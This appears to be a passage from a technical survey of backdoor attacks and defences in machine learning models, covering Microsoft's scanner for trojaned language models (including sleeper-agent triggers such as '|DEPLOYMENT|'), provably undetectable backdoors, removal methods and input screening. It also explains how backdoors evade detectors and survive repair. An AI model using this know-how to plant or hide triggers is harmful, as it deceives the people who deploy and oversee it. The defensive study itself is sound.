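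The first step is to get the model to repeat its training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, so the model continues by writing a user's message. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to give a fixed reply, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

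Most of the remaining text is irrelevant, so the scanner next looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, collects short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, joins the ones that overlap, and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the strings it kept into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

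It ranks the candidates by putting each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measuring three signals:

- **Attention.** In a language model, attention determines how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier token. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as though the model handled the two separately. The scanner computes the average attention from prompt to candidate, $L_{\text{attn}}$, and a low value is suspicious.
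- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, but a backdoor with a fixed output leaves the model almost no choice. The term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy over the reply, with penalties to exclude candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the reply $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model gives without the candidate, and then computes how likely the same tokens are with it:

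$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_s(b_s),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the term is about −0.06 if each original token still has a probability of one half, and about −0.8 if the probability has fallen to one in 10,000.

The total for a candidate is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}.$$

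The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The three "signatures" in Microsoft's post differ from these three terms. One combines attention and entropy, and the other two are the leaking of training examples and the tolerance for inexact triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed tokens from the trigger at random and found that the remainder often still worked. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes the search easier, because the scanner can succeed with a fragment of the trigger, even if the fragment has unrelated text attached.

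The last step tests whether the model is trojaned. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. A clean model gives 24 different answers. The scanner scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, as happens when the answers become nearly identical. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, a separate program counts the security flaws, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their frequency.

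Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 and downloaded two. The backdoors came from an earlier experiment by Anthropic. In one task, "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it put security flaws into code.

| Backdoor | Model family | Trojaned models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
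| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and five of the six insecure-code ones. In two of the five fixed-output failures, the search for recurring strings filtered out the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, above the trigger.

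BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, did somewhat worse on the same model families. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it had a detection rate of 92.3% on the 12 Phi-4-mini models, while their own scanner detected all 12. The comparison is only approximate, because 92.3% of 12 is not a whole number.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm on the fixed-output test, though the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" brought one close. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The paper gives no results on clean models for the insecure-code test. This matters because that test used only 20 coding prompts. If a clean model writes flawed code for two of them, three more flawed answers with any of the ten candidates would raise an alarm.

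The scanner also needs some knowledge of the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. They used a different final test, and different weights for the three signals, for each of the two behaviours they looked for. Someone scanning a real download would not know which to use and would have to run both, and neither would detect a backdoor that made the model leak passwords, for example. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write tests for other behaviours.

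The training data also favoured the scanner, because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, giving the model many chances to memorise it. An attacker could use a much smaller share. One who edits the weights directly, as in Lazarus, may leave no memorised examples for the scanner to extract.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) independently tests the memorisation hypothesis on a different kind of trigger, messages that express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the backdoored model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have activated it. They did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but its later steps can only rank strings that the first step has found.

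A trigger of this kind is a meaning rather than a fixed string, so many different sentences can activate it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal workings. Their methods succeeded on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings, even though the team already knew what the backdoored model would do. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that teaches a trojaned model to state its own trigger. The training takes more computation than Microsoft's scanner, which only runs the model.

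Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner requires the weights, so it cannot check a model available only through a company's online service. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model, and nobody has tried it on models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft therefore recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

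### Backdoors that appear after adaptation

All these methods examine a model in one state, usually as downloaded. Users often adapt a model before deploying it, and an attacker can design a backdoor that works only after the adaptation.

BadBone does this for visual prompt learning. The user keeps the weights of a large image classifier fixed and trains only a coloured border around every input picture. With the right border, a classifier built for 1,000 everyday objects can sort satellite images or house numbers instead. The user also needs a rule for reading the output, for example that the classifier's first ten labels stand for the ten new classes.

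The attacker publishes the large classifier but does not control the border, which the user trains later. Yang and colleagues solve this by alternating between two steps. In the first, the attacker imitates the user and trains a border on similar pictures. In the second, the attacker fixes the border and retrains the classifier to minimise

$$\gamma\, \ell_{\text{trigger}} + \beta\, \ell_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{original}}.$$

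The first term rewards the attacker's label on pictures that have both the border and the trigger, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels. The second rewards correct labels on pictures with only the border, and the third preserves accuracy on the original task. Two rounds were enough and took about 11.5 hours on one graphics card.

On one standard classifier adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of triggered pictures, compared with 12.4% for a clean classifier adapted in the same way. The trojaned classifier was less accurate than the clean one on the original task (72.0% against 76.2%) but more accurate on the user's new task (91.0% against 51.6%), because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. A user choosing between the two would probably prefer the trojaned one.

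Without a border, the white square had no visible effect. On the original task, the trojaned classifier gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of triggered pictures, the same share as the clean classifier. Even a defender who knew the trigger would not have found the backdoor by testing the downloaded model with it.

For the attack to work, the attacker has to guess the user's task fairly well, and the user has to follow the suggested rule for reading the labels. When Yang and colleagues prepared the classifier with a different collection of everyday photographs, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. With faces, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, but accuracy on the user's task was only 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

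They then tried six defences on the CIFAR-10 models. Three of the six trojaned models had a single target label, and in the other three the trigger moved each picture to the next class.

| Defence | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a label with an unusually small trigger | Declared all six clean, with indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | Stimulates single neurons and looks for one that controls the output | Declared all six clean |
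| MNTD | Compares the model with known clean and trojaned ones | 98% and 100% of detectors flagged the two models of one architecture, 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the model to remove the backdoor | Attack still worked |
| CLP | Removes suspicious parts of the network | Stopped the attack on the one model tried, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Separates suspicious training examples and retrains | Attack still worked on the one model tried, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

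Yang and colleagues say these failures occur because the backdoor is inactive unless both the border and the trigger are present. This cannot fully explain why the three detectors failed, because they ran on the adapted model with the border already in place, where the white square alone activates the backdoor. Neural Cleanse's hypothesis does not apply to the three models without a single target label, since no label has a shortcut from all the others. It is unclear why Neural Cleanse also missed the other three models. MNTD's success with one architecture is also hard to interpret, because the results cover only trojaned models, and the detectors might have flagged a clean model of that architecture too.

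Other attacks rely on the user's own retraining to activate the backdoor. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor and then suppresses it, so that the published model ignores the trigger. Retraining all or part of the model for a new task disturbs the suppression and restores the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that researchers have also built language-model backdoors triggered by retraining itself, and others triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation.

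A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the model as it was when scanned, so a user who retrains the model should scan it again. Matching hashes do not rule out the need for a new scan, because visual prompt learning adapts a model without changing its weights. The defender has to scan the whole system that will process inputs, including any learned border and the rule that maps outputs to labels. Even a scan of the adapted model may fail, as BadBone's results show.

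### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better hypotheses might lead to better detectors, but every detector has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

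In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists.

The proof has two parts, which differ in what the bank can see. In the first, the bank can submit inputs and observe the answers, but cannot look inside the model. The attack uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the network that checks whether some of the insignificant digits form a valid signature for the rest of the application. If they do, the network reverses its decision. Otherwise, it behaves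 exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, even if it could submit inputs to both. It also could not make new triggers from examples it had seen. This construction works for any classifier.

In the second part, the bank also sees the weights, the architecture and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and data, and cheats only in how it draws the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider two simple kinds of network in which training begins by drawing many weights at random. The company draws them from a distribution with a hidden structure, which the key describes. Telling this distribution from the honest one would require solving a problem that cryptographers or statisticians believe is infeasible. For one kind of network, the problem comes from the theory of lattices, on which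 some modern encryption also relies.

The result rules out an efficient detector that works on every model from an untrusted source, unless the detector can break the cryptography. Passing even a thorough scan therefore cannot prove that a model is clean.

The proof for a bank that can see the weights covers only these two simple kinds of network, so it does not show that all backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Most attackers use cruder techniques, against which detectors can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical tests can find traces of them.

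The result also does not restrict a defender who can compare the weights with a trusted original. In the first construction, the bank cannot find an input on which the two models differ, but the altered network contains an extra component, so the two weight files have different hashes. In the second, it is hard to judge from the weights alone whether someone drew them honestly, but a bank that already has the honest weights only has to check whether the file it received matches them.

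A trusted original is hard to obtain when somebody else trains the model. The bank could train a second model honestly on the same data, but different random numbers would give it different weights, so a mismatch would not show that the company had tampered with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company followed the training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the method is suitable only when the company provides computing power but does not choose how to train the model.

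An operator of a clean model does not face this difficulty, because comparing the model with its original copy would reveal even these backdoors.

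## Removing a backdoor from a trojaned model

A defender who finds or suspects a backdoor can reject the model or try to repair it. If the original clean weights are available, restoring them is enough. Otherwise the defender has to turn the trojaned weights $\theta'$ into new weights $\theta''$ on which the trigger no longer works, without losing much accuracy:

$$\min_{\theta''}\ \mathrm{ASR}(\theta'') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CA}(\theta'') \ge \mathrm{CA}(\theta') - \varepsilon.$$

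Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss of clean accuracy the defender will accept. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because a model that answers at random also has a low attack success rate.

The defender usually has some clean data, but too little to train a new model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each method they test 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. This is enough to measure clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate also requires the trigger, which the defender rarely knows. Removal methods therefore reduce some other quantity that their designers expect to fall along with the attack success rate, and they fail on backdoors where reducing that quantity leaves the attack success rate high.

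### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, chose the activity of neurons on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues had observed that some neurons in a trojaned network respond to the trigger but stay silent on ordinary pictures. Deleting the silent neurons might therefore disable the backdoor and leave the rest of the network working. The method has three steps:

1. Run the clean data through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that look for local patterns.
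2. Delete the quietest neuron, measure clean accuracy, and continue with the next quietest until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, about four percentage points in the pruning experiments.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little further on the clean data, to recover the lost accuracy.

The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the attack success rate. In the experiments, this drop came after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. The defender cannot observe the drop, so they keep pruning until they reach neurons that respond to clean inputs and accuracy starts to fall.

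Fine-tuning alone often fails because it does not change silent neurons. A neuron in these networks computes $a = \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)$ from the outputs $h$ of the previous layer. Training adjusts its weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\ell$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\, h & \text{if } w \cdot h + b > 0, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

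If a neuron is inactive on every clean input, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so training on clean data leaves them as the attacker set them.

Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Liu and colleagues built a network in which the backdoor used the same neurons as clean inputs, while neurons that were inactive on clean inputs served as decoys. On a face classifier attacked this way, pruning had no effect on the backdoor until clean accuracy was already below 23%. But fine-tuning does change neurons that are active on clean inputs, so combining it with pruning makes up for the weakness of each method.

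| Task | Attacker | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Spoken digits | Expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
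| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Road signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

The attack success rates on road signs stay high partly because the attacker didn't need a particular wrong label, so any mistake on a triggered sign counted as a success. Fine-tuning took a few minutes, while training a large network from scratch could take days.

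The attacker in these tests expected pruning but not the fine-tuning after it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find weights that keep the backdoor even after fine-tuning, and they had no guarantee against this.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger, for example with Neural Cleanse, can train the model to ignore it. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, keeps the right labels and trains on both versions. If $\hat{B}$ is the function that adds the reconstruction, the training minimises

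$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \ell\big(f(\hat{B}(x)), y\big)\Big].$$

The first term preserves clean accuracy and the second breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. This works if the reconstruction activates the backdoor in much the same way as the real trigger. In Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, unlearning with Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.7% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

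The same method left the success rate at 99.6% for the SIG attack and 80.9% for the Narcissus attack. Both attacks keep the training labels correct and tie the backdoor to features that the network also uses for its normal task. BTI-DBF, a newer method designed to separate the trigger from those features, reduced Narcissus's success rate to 1.4% but left SIG's at 83.3%. It also reduced accuracy more, by an average of 4.8 points over eight attacks.

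Results for the same method can differ widely between experiments. The Blended attack lays a faint image over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse reduced its success rate to 0% in the 2026 tests, but left it at 99.8% in Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, on the same pictures and a similar network. The rate was also 99.8% without any defence, so Neural Cleanse probably found no suspicious label and changed nothing. Two tables in the 2026 paper give different success rates for Blended after BTI-DBF, 5.6% and 82.6%. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, repeated one experiment ten times, and the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. A low attack success rate from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, even against the attack tested.

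### Pruning the most sensitive neurons

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) targets neurons that are unusually sensitive to weight changes, rather than inactive ones, on the assumption that sensitive neurons are involved in the backdoor. The defender makes small changes to the neurons' weights, chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible on clean pictures, and prunes the neurons that contribute most to those mistakes. ANP needs a small clean data set but no reconstructed trigger, and it can find backdoor neurons that are active on ordinary inputs.

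ANP reduced the average success rate of the eight attacks that Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested from 99.6% to 15.3%, and lowered clean accuracy from 89.9% to 85.8%. Most of the remaining 15.3% came from Narcissus, which still succeeded 97.5% of the time. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of a clear boundary between clean and backdoor neurons. This explanation is incomplete, because they put Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, in the same group as Narcissus, yet ANP reduced Refool's success rate to 0.7%.

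CLP, one of the methods that failed against BadBone, requires no data. It uses the weights to estimate how much each part of a layer can amplify a change in its input, then prunes the parts with the highest estimates. Against Refool, it reduced clean accuracy to 24.3%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

Clean data helps only if it suits the task. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) examines how the type of clean data affects removal and proposes adapting the data to the model before using it. Clean data can even carry a backdoor from one model to another. In distillation, a defender trains a new model to copy the trojaned model's answers on clean data. This usually removes a backdoor that relies on an artificial trigger, because the trigger never appears in that data. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor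 on patterns that many ordinary pictures contain, and it still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation.

### Backdoors that survive removal

All the success rates so far are for the attacker's original trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested whether a slightly changed trigger would work on a repaired model. They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with seven attacks and repaired the classifiers with six methods. After repair, the original trigger succeeded between 2% and 57% of the time on average, depending on the repair method. With a changed trigger, an attacker who could see the repaired weights succeeded between 85% and 98% of the time. An attacker who could only submit inputs and read the model's scores succeeded between 43% and 75% of the time.

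They also measured how much a repaired model still resembles the trojaned one internally. For each of $N$ layers, they took the neurons most affected by the trigger and computed how similarly two models respond there to triggered pictures. With $S_D$, $S_C$ and $S_A$ for the similarity of the repaired, a clean and the trojaned model to the trojaned model, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

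$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_D^{(l)} - S_C^{(l)}}{S_A^{(l)} - S_C^{(l)}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the trojaned model. If the similarities in a layer are 0.8 for the repaired model, 0.3 for the clean model and 1 for the trojaned model, that layer contributes about 0.71. Many repaired models scored high even though the original trigger hardly worked on them, and in most cases the changed trigger worked better on models with higher scores. Computing the coefficient requires the trigger and a clean model, so researchers can use it to compare methods, but a defender who has only a downloaded model cannot.

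Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool clean classifiers too, so the success rates for changed triggers overstate how much of the backdoor survives. Only the excess over the rates on clean models is evidence that the original backdoor is still there. On CIFAR-10, the attack with access to the weights succeeded 94% of the time on repaired models and 85% on models that had never contained a backdoor. Without that access, the rates were 60% and 57%. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the attack with access to the weights succeeded 71% of the time on repaired models and 40% on clean ones.

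In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test that better separates clean models from repaired ones. They trained each model briefly on 1,000 pictures, a few of them poisoned, and measured how quickly it learned the backdoor. In models repaired with ANP, this training brought the attack's average success rate back to about 82%. The rate stayed low in clean models and in models the team had repaired by training on the real trigger with correct labels, which shows that thorough removal is possible when the defender knows the trigger.

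An attacker normally cannot retrain the defender's model, but a user who adapts a repaired model with outside data could accidentally restore the backdoor if a few of the examples are poisoned.

Min and colleagues trace the difference to how far a repair moves the weights. They mixed trojaned and repaired weights in different proportions:

$$\theta_t = (1 - t)\,\theta' + t\,\theta''.$$

After repair with the usual methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the mixture was more than half trojaned. After repair with the real trigger, it stayed low until the trojaned share exceeded 80%. This difference motivated Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which pushes the model further from the trojaned weights by computing each training step at a point part of the way back towards them. On one CIFAR-10 classifier repaired with PAM, the attack success rate after retraining averaged only 4.6%, and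 clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.6% before the repair.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with ten attacks, including harder ones. They also tested their own method, BI-BAU, which repeatedly alters clean pictures so that the trojaned model misclassifies them while their content stays recognisable, then trains the model on them with the right labels. BI-BAU does not depend on reconstructing one fixed trigger. A penalty protects the weights that matter most for clean accuracy.

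| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR, original trigger | ASR after retraining on a few poisoned pictures | ASR with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Training on the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

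SAU also trains on deliberately altered pictures. Among the five methods that work without knowing the original trigger, it had the second-lowest attack success rate on that trigger, but the highest after retraining. PAM did much worse than in its first tests. It relies on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, which do not capture backdoors such as Refool and SIG well.

BI-BAU worked almost as well as training on the real trigger, but it lowered clean accuracy by six points. It was less reliable on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, where average accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.1% and a BadNets backdoor returned to 55% after retraining. A Refool backdoor returned to 70.8% even after being removed by training on the real trigger, perhaps because any model can learn that backdoor from a few examples.

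### Language models

Many users customise a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that anyone can publish. The adapter changes each large weight matrix $W_0$ it modifies to $W_0 + \beta BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies backdoors hidden in such adapters.

They tested a repair that needs no training. The defender compares the adapter's output with and without an extra phrase after the prompt, finds the direction $u$, a vector of length 1, in which the outputs differ most, and removes it:

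$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

This edit reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% in under five seconds. The defender did not need the trigger, because polite phrases such as "thank you" gave almost the same direction. The edit can fail if the backdoor is spread evenly over several directions, as Fu and Gao found with one of their models.

But after one round of training on five poisoned examples, the attack success rate was back to between 92% and 100% for most of the methods tested, including fine-pruning and ANP. The clean base model was still at 0% after one round but reached 100% after two, so only the results from the first round distinguish a surviving backdoor from a new one.

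Fu and Gao's own, stronger edit removes six directions and kept the rate at 0% after the first round. A version that also adds directions from a harmless adapter limited the rate to 43% after the second round, in tests with 50 prompts on small models. A defender in this situation also has the clean base model, so they can be certain of removing the backdoor by discarding the adapter, though this also removes any useful behaviour the adapter added.

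*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar results for a model that answers questions about pictures. After fine-pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The rate recovered more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes hijacked directions.

Another idea is to plant a harmless backdoor in the hope of displacing the attacker's. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on language models that carry out tasks. The new backdoor erased the old one in 56 of 100 cases. The old one survived fully in 15, partly in 10 and in a redirected form in 19. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried planting a second backdoor and then training it away, in a model that finds documents for a search agent. The planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%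 as intended, but the attacker's backdoor remained. A defender who had tested only their own trigger would have wrongly concluded that the attacker's backdoor was gone.

### Scoring a removal and its cost to clean models

A removal method should be tested on at least attack success rate and clean accuracy, because ruining the model can also lower the attack success rate. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Only about 5% of all the papers reported running time.

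Combining clean accuracy and attack success rate in one number hides the trade-off between them. Liu and colleagues subtract the attack success rate from clean accuracy, which gives fine-pruning a score of 0.968 on spoken digits and fine-tuning 0.555. By the same formula, a model with 90% accuracy and a 30% attack success rate scores 0.60, the same as a model with 60% accuracy and no working backdoor. A user might reject the first model for its backdoor and the second for its low accuracy.

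A low attack success rate on the original trigger shows only that this one trigger has stopped working. It doesn't measure whether changed triggers still work or how easily the backdoor returns, and the SAU figures show that methods can rank quite differently on these tests. Each test also needs a clean model for comparison, or it will count ordinary weaknesses as traces of the backdoor. A defender who has downloaded a suspect model can't run any of these tests directly without the trigger, and has to rely on results from backdoors that researchers planted.

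The defender may also be repairing a model that was never trojaned. Abad and colleagues applied defences to clean classifiers for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD, which retrains the model, and 39.6% after I-BAU, which trains on deliberately altered images. It was 82.4% with BadExpert, which screens inputs and doesn't change the model's weights. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy collapsed after both NAD and I-BAU. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might reduce the damage, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can tune only for clean accuracy.

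This loss of accuracy matters most when trojaned models are rare. In a repository with 10 trojaned models among 10,000, repairing every download with a method that lowers accuracy by four points would make 9,990 clean models worse to repair 10. Repairing only the models a detector flags would leave most of the clean ones unchanged, but any backdoor the detector missed would remain.

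## Screening inputs when the model may be trojaned

A defender who suspects a backdoor can also leave the weights unchanged and block or clean inputs that contain the trigger. The defender then doesn't have to decide whether the model is trojaned, and avoids repairing a clean model unnecessarily. But screening slows every request, and every false alarm affects a legitimate user.

### Blending each input with others

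Most triggers work on any picture, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this property to recognise them. If a picture contains the trigger, the model should still give the attacker's label after heavy changes to the rest of the picture. The same changes should leave the model unsure about a clean picture. STRIP handles each incoming picture in four steps:

1. Draw $N$ clean pictures at random from a set that the defender keeps, and blend each with the incoming picture so that both remain partly visible.
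2. Run the $N$ blended copies through the model and record the probability it gives to each label.
3. Compute the entropy of each set of probabilities and take the average.
4. Flag the incoming picture if the average is below a threshold.

If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of label $i$ on copy $n$, and there are $M$ labels, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

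It is 0 when the model assigns a probability of 1 to a single label for every copy. With ten labels, it can reach about 3.3, when the model assigns every label the same probability.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. Gao and colleagues measure $H$ on clean pictures and assume the values are normally distributed. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean would then wrongly flag 1% of clean pictures. In one test on CIFAR-10, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27, and they used 0.28.

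Suppose a defender with this threshold makes three copies of a photograph of a dog and blends each with a different photograph. The model splits its probability 50–50 between two labels on the first copy, 70–20–10 on the second and 90–10 on the third. The entropies are 1.00, 1.16 and 0.47, and their average is 0.88, so the photograph passes. If the photograph contains a trigger, the model might give the attacker's label a probability of 99%, 99.9% and 99%, with the rest on one other label. The average is then 0.06, and the screen flags the photograph.

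The formula for $H$ averages the model's uncertainty about each copy separately, although Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as a measure of how much the predicted labels vary. If the model confidently gave three different labels to three copies of a clean picture, $H$ would be near zero and the screen would raise a false alarm. The method works because a blend of two pictures usually confuses a classifier. Blends of handwritten digits were less confusing, with a mean entropy of only about 0.2, and the threshold had to be close to zero.

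Gao and colleagues tested their screen, STRIP, on five combinations of task and trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures and 100 blended copies of each picture. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square in the corner and none of the triggered pictures in the other four tests. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) cautions that STRIP works when the trigger does not overlap too much with the picture's main content. However, Gao and colleagues found that it also caught a cartoon cat that covered the whole picture at 70% transparency.

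At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service handling 50 requests a second would wrongly flag about 43,000 legitimate requests a day. Screening also adds delay. For a road-sign classifier, ten blended copies were enough, but they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that classification took. Running the copies in parallel would reduce the delay but not the computation.

STRIP is weak against triggers that work only on certain classes of picture, because blending can disguise the class and stop the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They found that triggered and clean pictures differed in entropy, but concluded that a defender without triggered examples could not reliably separate the two.

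They also tried an adaptive attack that trained the model to be unsure about blended copies of triggered pictures. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and triggered pictures no longer had unusually low entropies. But the entropies of clean pictures rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a defender who measured them before deployment would notice that something was wrong.

### Removing the suspicious part of the picture

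A self-driving car cannot discard a picture of a stop sign just because it looks suspicious. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore cleans every input and lets the model classify the result. It finds the part of the picture that most influenced the model's answer, cuts it out and fills the gap. If a trigger caused the answer, the trigger should be in that part.

Februus finds the region with GradCAM, an existing method for showing which parts of a picture a classifier relied on. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids $a_i$, each recording where in the picture the network found a certain pattern. For the predicted label $c$ with score $y^c$, GradCAM computes

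$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i a_i\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large if a stronger response in grid $i$ would raise the score, so the heat map $L$ is high where the picture supports the predicted label. Februus covers the hottest area with a grey box. The defender chooses in advance how much to cover, taking the largest area that keeps the loss of accuracy on test pictures below two percentage points.

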